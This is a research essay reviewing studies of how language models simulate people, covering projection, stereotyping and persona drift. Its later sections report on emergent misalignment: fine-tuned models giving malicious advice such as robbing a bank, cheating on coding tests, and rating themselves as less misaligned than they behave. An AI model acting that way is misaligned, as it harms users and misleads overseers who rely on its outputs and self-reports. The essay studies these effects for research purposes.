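Tests of knowledge are cleaner because researchers can specify exactly what the target doesn't know. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Gemini 3.5 play people who knew little about subjects such as dietary supplements. The researchers told each model that the person had never heard of a certain item, such as psyllium husk. The model then rated that item and a made-up one with a similar name, "psyllyer humb", from 1 to 7 as that person would.

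Across 88 real items with favorable facts on record, the models rated the real item an average of 0.32 points higher than the fake one. The difference ranged from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yet when the researchers asked two of the models directly whether the person knew the real item, the models never answered yes in 192 questions.

The models might have used what they knew about an item or merely responded to a name they recognized. Items with known unfavorable facts help to separate these explanations, because specific knowledge should lower their ratings and mere recognition should raise them. Real household chemicals, rated on a question about a known hazard, scored 0.57 points below fake ones, while real brands, rated on whether the person would buy them, scored 0.63 points above fake ones. Each explanation therefore seems to hold in some cases, but the wording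 of the question changed along with the kind of item, so their effects can't be separated.

This resembles the experiment in which hurried students' private knowledge of Tom's evening affected how they thought a friend would take his message. It is the clearest evidence of projection in recent models, but the effect is modest. In a version without the explicit statement of ignorance, uninformed characters rated fake items 3.37 and favorable real ones 3.89. An expert character rated the real ones 5.51, so the models kept most of their knowledge out of the uninformed characters' answers.

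Some of the remaining difference might not be projection. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk could still prefer it to psyllyer humb, because "husk" sounds more like food. Lee and colleagues had no ratings from uninformed people for comparison.

### The pull of a default answer

A model might also give roughly the same answer for every target as it gives when it has no information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* using "digital twins", each a model given extensive information about one real person. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then had the person and the twin answer new questions in 19 studies.

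The table compares the twins with versions that had less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | .629 | .001 |
| None | .734 | .080 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| More than 500 answers | .748 | .197 |

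On average, the twins' answers differed from the real people's answers by 0.252 of the scale. They differed less from the answers of the model with no information (0.175) and the model with only demographic facts (0.132). Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins stayed too close to the underlying model and relied too heavily on demographics.

The distances alone don't establish either conclusion. Someone with little useful information about a person should guess close to the average. If the available information has a correlation of .2 with people's answers, the best linear guesses will vary only a fifth as much as the answers. Such guesses will be close to one another and far from most of the real people, even without projection or stereotyping. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 measures. This reduced variation is a serious fault in a simulated population, but it can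 result from sensible predictions about individuals.

The twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts and were more likely to believe that people are fair. Caution can't explain these errors, because they consistently lean one way. They could come from the assistant's own opinions or from the training text.

We also can't learn the assistant's own opinions from how a model answers when it has no information about the person. *PrivacySIM* (2026) includes a summary of GPT-5.4's reasoning about a privacy question when it had no description of the respondent. The plan in that summary was to simulate "a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes". A tendency to answer as such a person would is closer to Karniol's default, a general idea of what anyone would think, than to projection. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), characters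 with no described traits had much the same design preferences as detailed ones. This suggests that the details had little influence, but not that the model was answering with its own preferences.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the assistant's preferences underlie those of every character a model plays. The researchers trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a character's preferences from the network's internal activity, each on one character, and then applied them to another. If the assistant's preferences underlay every character's, the estimates should have leaned toward the assistant's. Instead, in 28 of 30 pairs, they were closer to the preferences of the character used to train the probe. This is only weak evidence against an underlying assistant, because a probe naturally carries over patterns from the character it was trained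 on.

### Speaking as a member of a group

The evidence for stereotyping is more direct. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write online comments and interview answers as members of various groups to find out when the writing became a caricature, dominated by the group rather than the topic.

They collected three kinds of text. In one, a member of the group discussed a topic. In another, an unspecified "person" discussed the same topic. In the third, the group member wrote with no topic at all. They then measured how far each text leaned toward words typical of the group and away from words typical of the topic. If $s$ is this lean, the exaggeration score is

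$$\frac{s(\text{group, topic}) - s(\text{person, topic})}{s(\text{group, no topic}) - s(\text{person, topic})}$$

A score of 0 means that the group member's comment is no closer to the group's typical words than anyone's would be, and a score of 1 means that it is as close as a comment with no topic. In one example, when GPT-4 simulated a nonbinary person responding to the topic of computers and electronics, it wrote about identity. In the online comments, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative characters had the highest average scores, and broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones.

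The score only compares GPT-4's outputs with each other, so it can't show whether a portrait is false. It can also miss stereotypes that don't replace the topic. GPT-4's portraits of women scored low, even though one of the women enthused about her new vacuum cleaner.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with people. They recruited 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities. For each identity, some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. In July and August 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna the same questions.

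One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society. The researchers used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, for 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. The comparisons are not independent, because all six measures scored the same answers.

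Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people rarely state their identity when they write, so text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders. A model asked to speak as a blind person may be predicting how sighted people write about blindness. Their experiment with names supports this explanation, since giving the character a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of calling him a Black man, often brought the model's answers closer to those of Black men.

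The models also portrayed groups as too uniform. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, turned the answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

Later training as an assistant is a more likely cause than the training loss, and none of the four models Wang and colleagues used was a base model. They blame the loss, which they say rewards the most likely answer. That isn't quite right, because putting all the probability on the most common answer raises the loss, as in the example with two authors.

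### Stereotyping by party

The problem persists in current models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had the models answer the same questions. It compared the simulated respondents with the real ones on three American surveys, but tested GPT-6.1-Sol on only one.

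| Simulated respondents relative to real ones | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.5–3.2 times | 3.2–4.3 times | 7.6 times |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 83–91% | 56–63% | 41% |

The first row is partly explained by the models having only six facts about each person. Party was one of them, so even ideal guesses would depend on party more than real opinions do.

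The gap between the parties is better evidence of stereotyping. A model that accurately represents the average Democrat and the average Republican should predict this gap correctly, even if it has little information about individuals. The main exception is a model that always gives a group's most common answer. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, such a model would predict a 100-point gap instead of a 20-point one.

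This could explain part of the result for GPT-6.1-Sol, which gave one answer per question. It also answered all of a person's questions together, which may have encouraged consistency. Neither point applies to Qwen and Gemma, because the researchers read the probability of every answer to each question and sampled answers from those probabilities. These two models do seem to exaggerate the difference between the parties.

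Making the models more random reduced the excess agreement between a simulated person's opinions on different issues, but it also made the person's answers change too much when a question was repeated. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked twice. With the usual remedies, including a higher temperature and invented life stories, Qwen's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people over ten days.

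Bang and colleagues did better by giving each simulated person stable departures from the party line, and giving more of them to people who rarely follow politics. On the survey with the ten-day follow-up, this brought Qwen's correlations between issues close to the human level, with 95% of human consistency. Qwen can evidently portray an unusual Republican if the prompt explains what is unusual about him, but otherwise it defaults to the party's usual positions.

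### Base models and assistants

A base model has no clear default persona, so it should have less to project than an assistant built from it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their assistant-trained versions. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller who might be lying.

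In 213 of 235 valid comparisons, the base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions than the assistant's did. But assistants did better on single-round games, by 57 comparisons to 14, and on choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other.

The reversal makes it unlikely that assistant training simply damages what a model has learned about people. Shapira and colleagues argue that the training shifts predictions toward behavior that people approve of or that textbooks recommend. In the single-round games, assistants' predictions correlated .41 on average with game theory's equilibrium, compared with .28 for base models. People's choices correlated .62 with the equilibrium, so this shift helped. In longer games, people bluff and retaliate, so a model that predicts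 textbook play does worse.

This result would be consistent with an assistant projecting a well-behaved persona onto the players, but also with training having changed the model's beliefs about people directly. The researchers recorded only predictions, so they can't tell whether an assistant's own moves would match them. The lean is hard to remove by instruction. When the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do, base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in the two games tested.

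Companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so these comparisons cover only models with downloadable weights. *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on group-level data, also found a tradeoff between standard assistant training and reproducing diverse opinions. The models did worse when simulating specific demographic groups.

### Centaur

Researchers can also train a model directly on what people do. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents such a model as a "foundation model of human cognition". The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a dataset of human behavior in psychology experiments. This training should discourage projection, because a model that predicted rational choices from everyone would have a higher loss whenever people chose otherwise.

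*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, accepts that the model predicts the decisions of some participants in its test data well and does very well on its creators' own benchmark. Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly because its internal activity became more aligned with human behavior during training. The critics doubt that a model thinks like people just because it behaves like them. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* supports this general point, because it found that agreement between people's choices and a model's is not enough to show that the same mechanism produced both.

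Centaur's accuracy may also depend on how closely a task resembles its training. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those they built on GPT. The researchers suggest that the older Llama model underlying Centaur, their own formatting or the unfamiliar questions could be responsible.

Centaur would be most useful for studying projection if researchers compared it with Llama. They could give both models gambles that appear in neither model's training data, and ask each model what it would choose and what people would choose. If Centaur predicted people's choices more accurately than Llama but its own choices were the same as Llama's, the extra training would have taught it about people without making it more like them.

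### Ames's regression for a model

No study seems to have used Ames's regression, which predicts ratings of a target from the rater's own answers and ratings of the target's group, to measure projection and stereotyping together in a language model. Peng and colleagues' work on digital twins comes closest, but the distances they report are not independent. If the demographic version and the version with no information resemble each other, a twin that resembles one will also tend to resemble the other.

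To apply the regression, a researcher could take several hundred statements and ask an assistant how well each describes itself, a typical surgeon, people in general and a particular surgeon, Claire, using separate conversations so that one set of answers can't influence another. For statement $i$, the regression would be

$$C_i = a + b_{\text{self}}\,A_i + b_{\text{group}}\,S_i + b_{\text{people}}\,P_i + e_i$$

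where $C_i$ is the rating of Claire, $A_i$ the assistant's rating of itself, $S_i$ its rating of surgeons, $P_i$ its rating of people in general and $e_i$ the error. A positive $b_{\text{self}}$ would suggest projection and a positive $b_{\text{group}}$ stereotyping. Including people in general deals with Karniol's default, which Ames's original version leaves out.

The statements should include many on which the assistant is unusual, such as statements about hiring by algorithm. If the assistant's own answers correlate at .9 with its ratings of people in general, the uncertainty in $b_{\text{self}}$ is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated, and the researcher needs about five times as many statements to compensate. Asking the same question repeatedly wouldn't solve this.

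As a check, a researcher could have the base model rate Claire, surgeons and people in general, then run the same regression with the *assistant's* answers as the self-ratings. The base model has had no assistant training, so any weight on those answers would have to come from something the two models share, such as training text. Only the extra weight in the assistant's own regression would be evidence of projection.

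Even that extra weight would only be a correlation. To test for causation, the researcher could train one copy of an assistant to express a preference for jazz and another to express a preference for country music, then ask both what Claire listens to. If the copy trained to prefer jazz were more likely to answer jazz, the training must have caused the difference. The researcher would still have to check that the training hadn't also taught that copy that jazz is popular, perhaps by asking both copies to estimate jazz's share of record sales.

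## Training and role-play experiments: does an imitated character become the model's own?

A language model that imitates a character could gradually take on the character's traits within one conversation, or further training could make those traits part of the model's default persona.

A fair test would follow the before-and-after design used in experiments on people. Researchers would measure the model's default persona, have the model imitate a character, then end the role-play and measure the default persona again. They would take the second measurement later in the same conversation to test for drift, or in a new conversation without the role-play instruction to test for lasting change. They would also have another copy of the model imitate a character with opposite traits, because a long conversation or extra training could change a model regardless of which character it imitated. No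 published experiment seems to meet all these conditions, but several come close.

### Drift within a conversation

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) moved from their default persona. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, while the researchers recorded its internal activity. In this activity, the roles differed most along a scale from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the default persona lay almost at the professional end. The "assistant axis" is the direction from the average role to the default persona.

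Another AI model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In a separate case study, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user that they were a "pioneer of the new kind of mind".

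Such drift is a safety problem, but it isn't absorption. The axis measures distance from the default persona, while absorption requires becoming more like a particular person. Qwen had begun expressing admiration for the user, but that doesn't show it had become more like them.

The model's position on the axis also seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, rather than on drift that builds up gradually. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If each message moved the model a little further from where it was, the messages should also predict the size of each move.

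One case study resembles a fair test. A user told Qwen to play a broker who arranged insider trading, and Qwen's activity moved away from the default. The activity returned to its usual range after the user asked for enough ordinary explanations. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests. The role had partly worn off, even though the instruction to play it was still in the conversation.

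Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that models can drift from their usual assistant character during long coding sessions. They took a real 9,643-step session with a coding assistant, copied the conversation at up to 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions. They then discarded the copies so that no question could affect a later answer. Asked for its favorite programming language, a model that would normally say it had no preferences might choose Python. In 17 of 23 models, answers sounded less like the usual assistant after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length, by at least 0.30 points on a 3-point scale.

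The two studies are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured activity while the models helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. The drift in the long sessions often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Shuffled and unrelated sessions caused about as much drift, and one short reminder of how to behave largely reversed it. The models had no character to imitate in these sessions, so the results probably reflect a change of tone.

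### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on good advice had no such effect, so the content of the advice must have caused the change. The researchers tested the models in new conversations without asking them to play a role. This was not a full test of absorption, because the training examples did not portray an identified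 character.

The change is also partial. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined three smaller models with emergent misalignment. Between 6% and 13% of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before training.

The leading explanation, as Marks and colleagues suggest, is that training examples work like evidence about what the assistant is like. Examples of bad advice point to a malicious or sarcastic character, so the model also starts showing that character's other traits.

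Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components called features. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. One was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Some reasoning models trained to give bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

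These interventions show that the feature affects behavior, but not that the model has adopted a single villainous character. Several of the other influential features involved sarcasm, and different kinds of bad advice activated different combinations of features. The change was also easy to reverse, since further training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

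*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues working with Anthropic, took a more direct approach. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the method. Researchers ask a model to show a trait, such as evil, then ask it to show the opposite, and record its average internal activity in each case. The persona vector is the difference:

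$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity makes the trait stronger. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors can be used to predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow training. Beckmann and Butlin add that training can have the same effect as constantly adding a fixed multiple of $v$ to the model's activity.

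If so, portraying an evil character and having an evil default persona can involve the same direction in the network. In role-play, the prompt moves the model along that direction, and the effect ends when the prompt is gone. After training, the model is already shifted in that direction before it receives a prompt.

### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting provides the most direct evidence on the difference between portraying a character and becoming one. Researchers add an instruction requesting an unwanted trait to the training examples, then test the model without that instruction.

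Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, though still often in capitals. The researchers then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. The instruction greatly reduced the misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow habit in each set, such as writing insecure code.

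The replies were the same with and without the instruction, so the difference must come from what the instruction had already explained. Suppose a model can answer only in English or Spanish, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to Spanish. When the training example is in Spanish, the push toward Spanish is proportional to

$$1 - p$$

If $p$ is .01 without the instruction, the push is .99. If the instruction raises $p$ to .95, the push is only .05, because the model was already likely to reply in Spanish. Tan and colleagues similarly explain that the instruction makes the reply less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

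Another experiment used invented characters. Researchers first taught a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then trained it on Spanish replies in capitals. Starting the training examples with "You are Bob" largely kept Spanish out of the model's default persona, about as well as asking for Spanish directly. Starting them with "You are Alice" did less to keep out capitals. Evidently, a model can learn from a character's words without adopting the character's habits, if the prompt names the character and earlier training has linked those habits to that name.

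A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), found that inoculation worked in four other settings. In one, they trained models on code that cheated by passing only the test shown in the request. The models later cheated less if their training requests had asked for such code. Irrelevant instructions worked much worse.

In most comparisons, instructions that brought out more of the bad behavior before training also prevented more of it afterward, with correlations from .57 to .90. This fits the idea that the instruction makes the reply less surprising. However, some instructions worked on a base model even though they had produced no cheating in it before training. That model may have learned during training to connect the instruction with the cheating, but the simple calculation above doesn't explain why.

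Inoculation doesn't remove the character either. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts not used in training could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. The models seem to have learned the malicious behavior but to show it mostly in certain contexts.

### Many authors instead of one

Examples of insecure code or bad advice all suggest the same kind of character. Pretraining text comes from many authors who disagree, so their influences on the default persona should partly cancel out.

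Suppose a share $s$ of the training examples are in Spanish and the rest are in French, with nothing to indicate which will come next. If the model currently gives Spanish a probability of $q$, the average push toward Spanish is

$$s(1-q) - (1-s)q = s - q$$

The push disappears when $q$ equals $s$. A model trained on one consistent author ($s = 1$) fully adopts that author's habit, while a model trained on a mixture settles on the mixture's proportions. Tan and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of Spanish and French replies, and it used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, the model answered in French because the labeled examples no longer counted toward its default.

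Misalignment tracks the share of bad training examples less closely. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was bad, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, so the bad examples had some effect on the model before its answers became misaligned.

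Pretraining text also usually contains clues about its author, which may work like an inoculation prompt. If a page is obviously by a Victorian novelist, the model can learn how Victorian novelists write without becoming more likely to write that way elsewhere. A model therefore probably absorbs less from any single author in pretraining than from the one unlabeled character it is trained on in these experiments.

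Pretraining does shape the default persona in another way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Some models saw extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

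| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the extra documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. When all the models had received the same assistant training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, so bad examples in pretraining do not always make the finished assistant worse.

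This influence is closer to stereotyping than to absorption. When the prompt describes the model as an AI, the model can infer how to behave from the way its training data portrays AI systems as a group. Tice and colleagues changed how the documents portrayed AI, so their results don't show whether a larger share of text by blunt human authors, for example, would make an assistant blunter.

Other evidence suggests that pretraining supplies the characters from which later training builds an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors for traits such as evil and flattery within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, and these vectors still affected the finished assistant. Lu and colleagues pushed two base models toward the assistant end of their axis, which then described themselves more like therapists and consultants. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in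 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to the features behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But finding a character's likely source doesn't show how much the mix of characters in the pretraining data determines which one becomes the default.

### Changed answers and changed self-descriptions

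Even if all of this is true, a model might produce worse answers without any change in its self-concept.

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for changes in what models represent as true. They used two methods to train Llama 3.3 70B to portray 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character. The second, a more intensive method called character training, taught the model to prefer in-character replies to its own and then trained it on self-descriptions written as the character.

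The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate how true it represented a statement to be, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They tested false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". For comparison, they tested a model with emergent misalignment on other false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

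| | Fine-tuning as a character | Character training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward "true" | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Stood by the claim when challenged | 14% | 62% | 56% |
| Reasoned from the claim on a related question | 35% | 70% | 82% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to sound like Darwin, but there was little sign that it represented Darwin's errors as true. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model can already portray, while emergent misalignment changes its worldview. Another difference may be that Darwin's answers make it obvious who is speaking, as an inoculation prompt would, whereas insecure code doesn't.

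The researchers tested both kinds of character-trained model with the instruction to play the character still present, so this was not a fair test of the default persona. That makes the 14% more striking, since the model usually abandoned Darwin's false beliefs even while playing Darwin. But the 62% after character training may only show that the model played the character well. The measure of truth may also partly track how plausible a statement sounds.

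Other researchers have asked retrained models to describe themselves. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct versions of the same material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average ratings of their own misalignment rose from .04 to .53 after the first training and fell to .19 after the second. Across 15 versions of the models, harmful behavior and self-ratings correlated at .79.

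The self-ratings recovered more than the behavior did. Among the trivia models, correct answers reduced self-rated harmfulness from .62 to .14, but actual harmfulness fell only from .71 to .43. A researcher who relied on the self-ratings would have thought these models had almost returned to normal.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split in six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. Each version read descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI and chose which one it resembled. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the badly behaved AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the well-behaved one, yet they answered 65% to 97% of questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

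The researchers also showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code version picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. Its behavior had changed much more than its description of itself, although on a broader set of questions it rated itself as somewhat more misaligned than the original model did.

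A model's self-description can match its behavior without the model having examined itself. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, a model portraying a villain will describe itself as a villain because the character would answer that way. People's self-ratings are also only indirect evidence of what they believe, but people don't normally answer a questionnaire as whichever character seems to fit the conversation.

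Self-descriptions may also affect behavior. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music. When the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on this version's descriptions of itself, it became slightly more misaligned overall than the version that had written them. Descriptions written by the original model had no similar effect. The model may have adopted the self-image in the misaligned version's descriptions. But models can also pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, so the content of the descriptions may not have caused the change.
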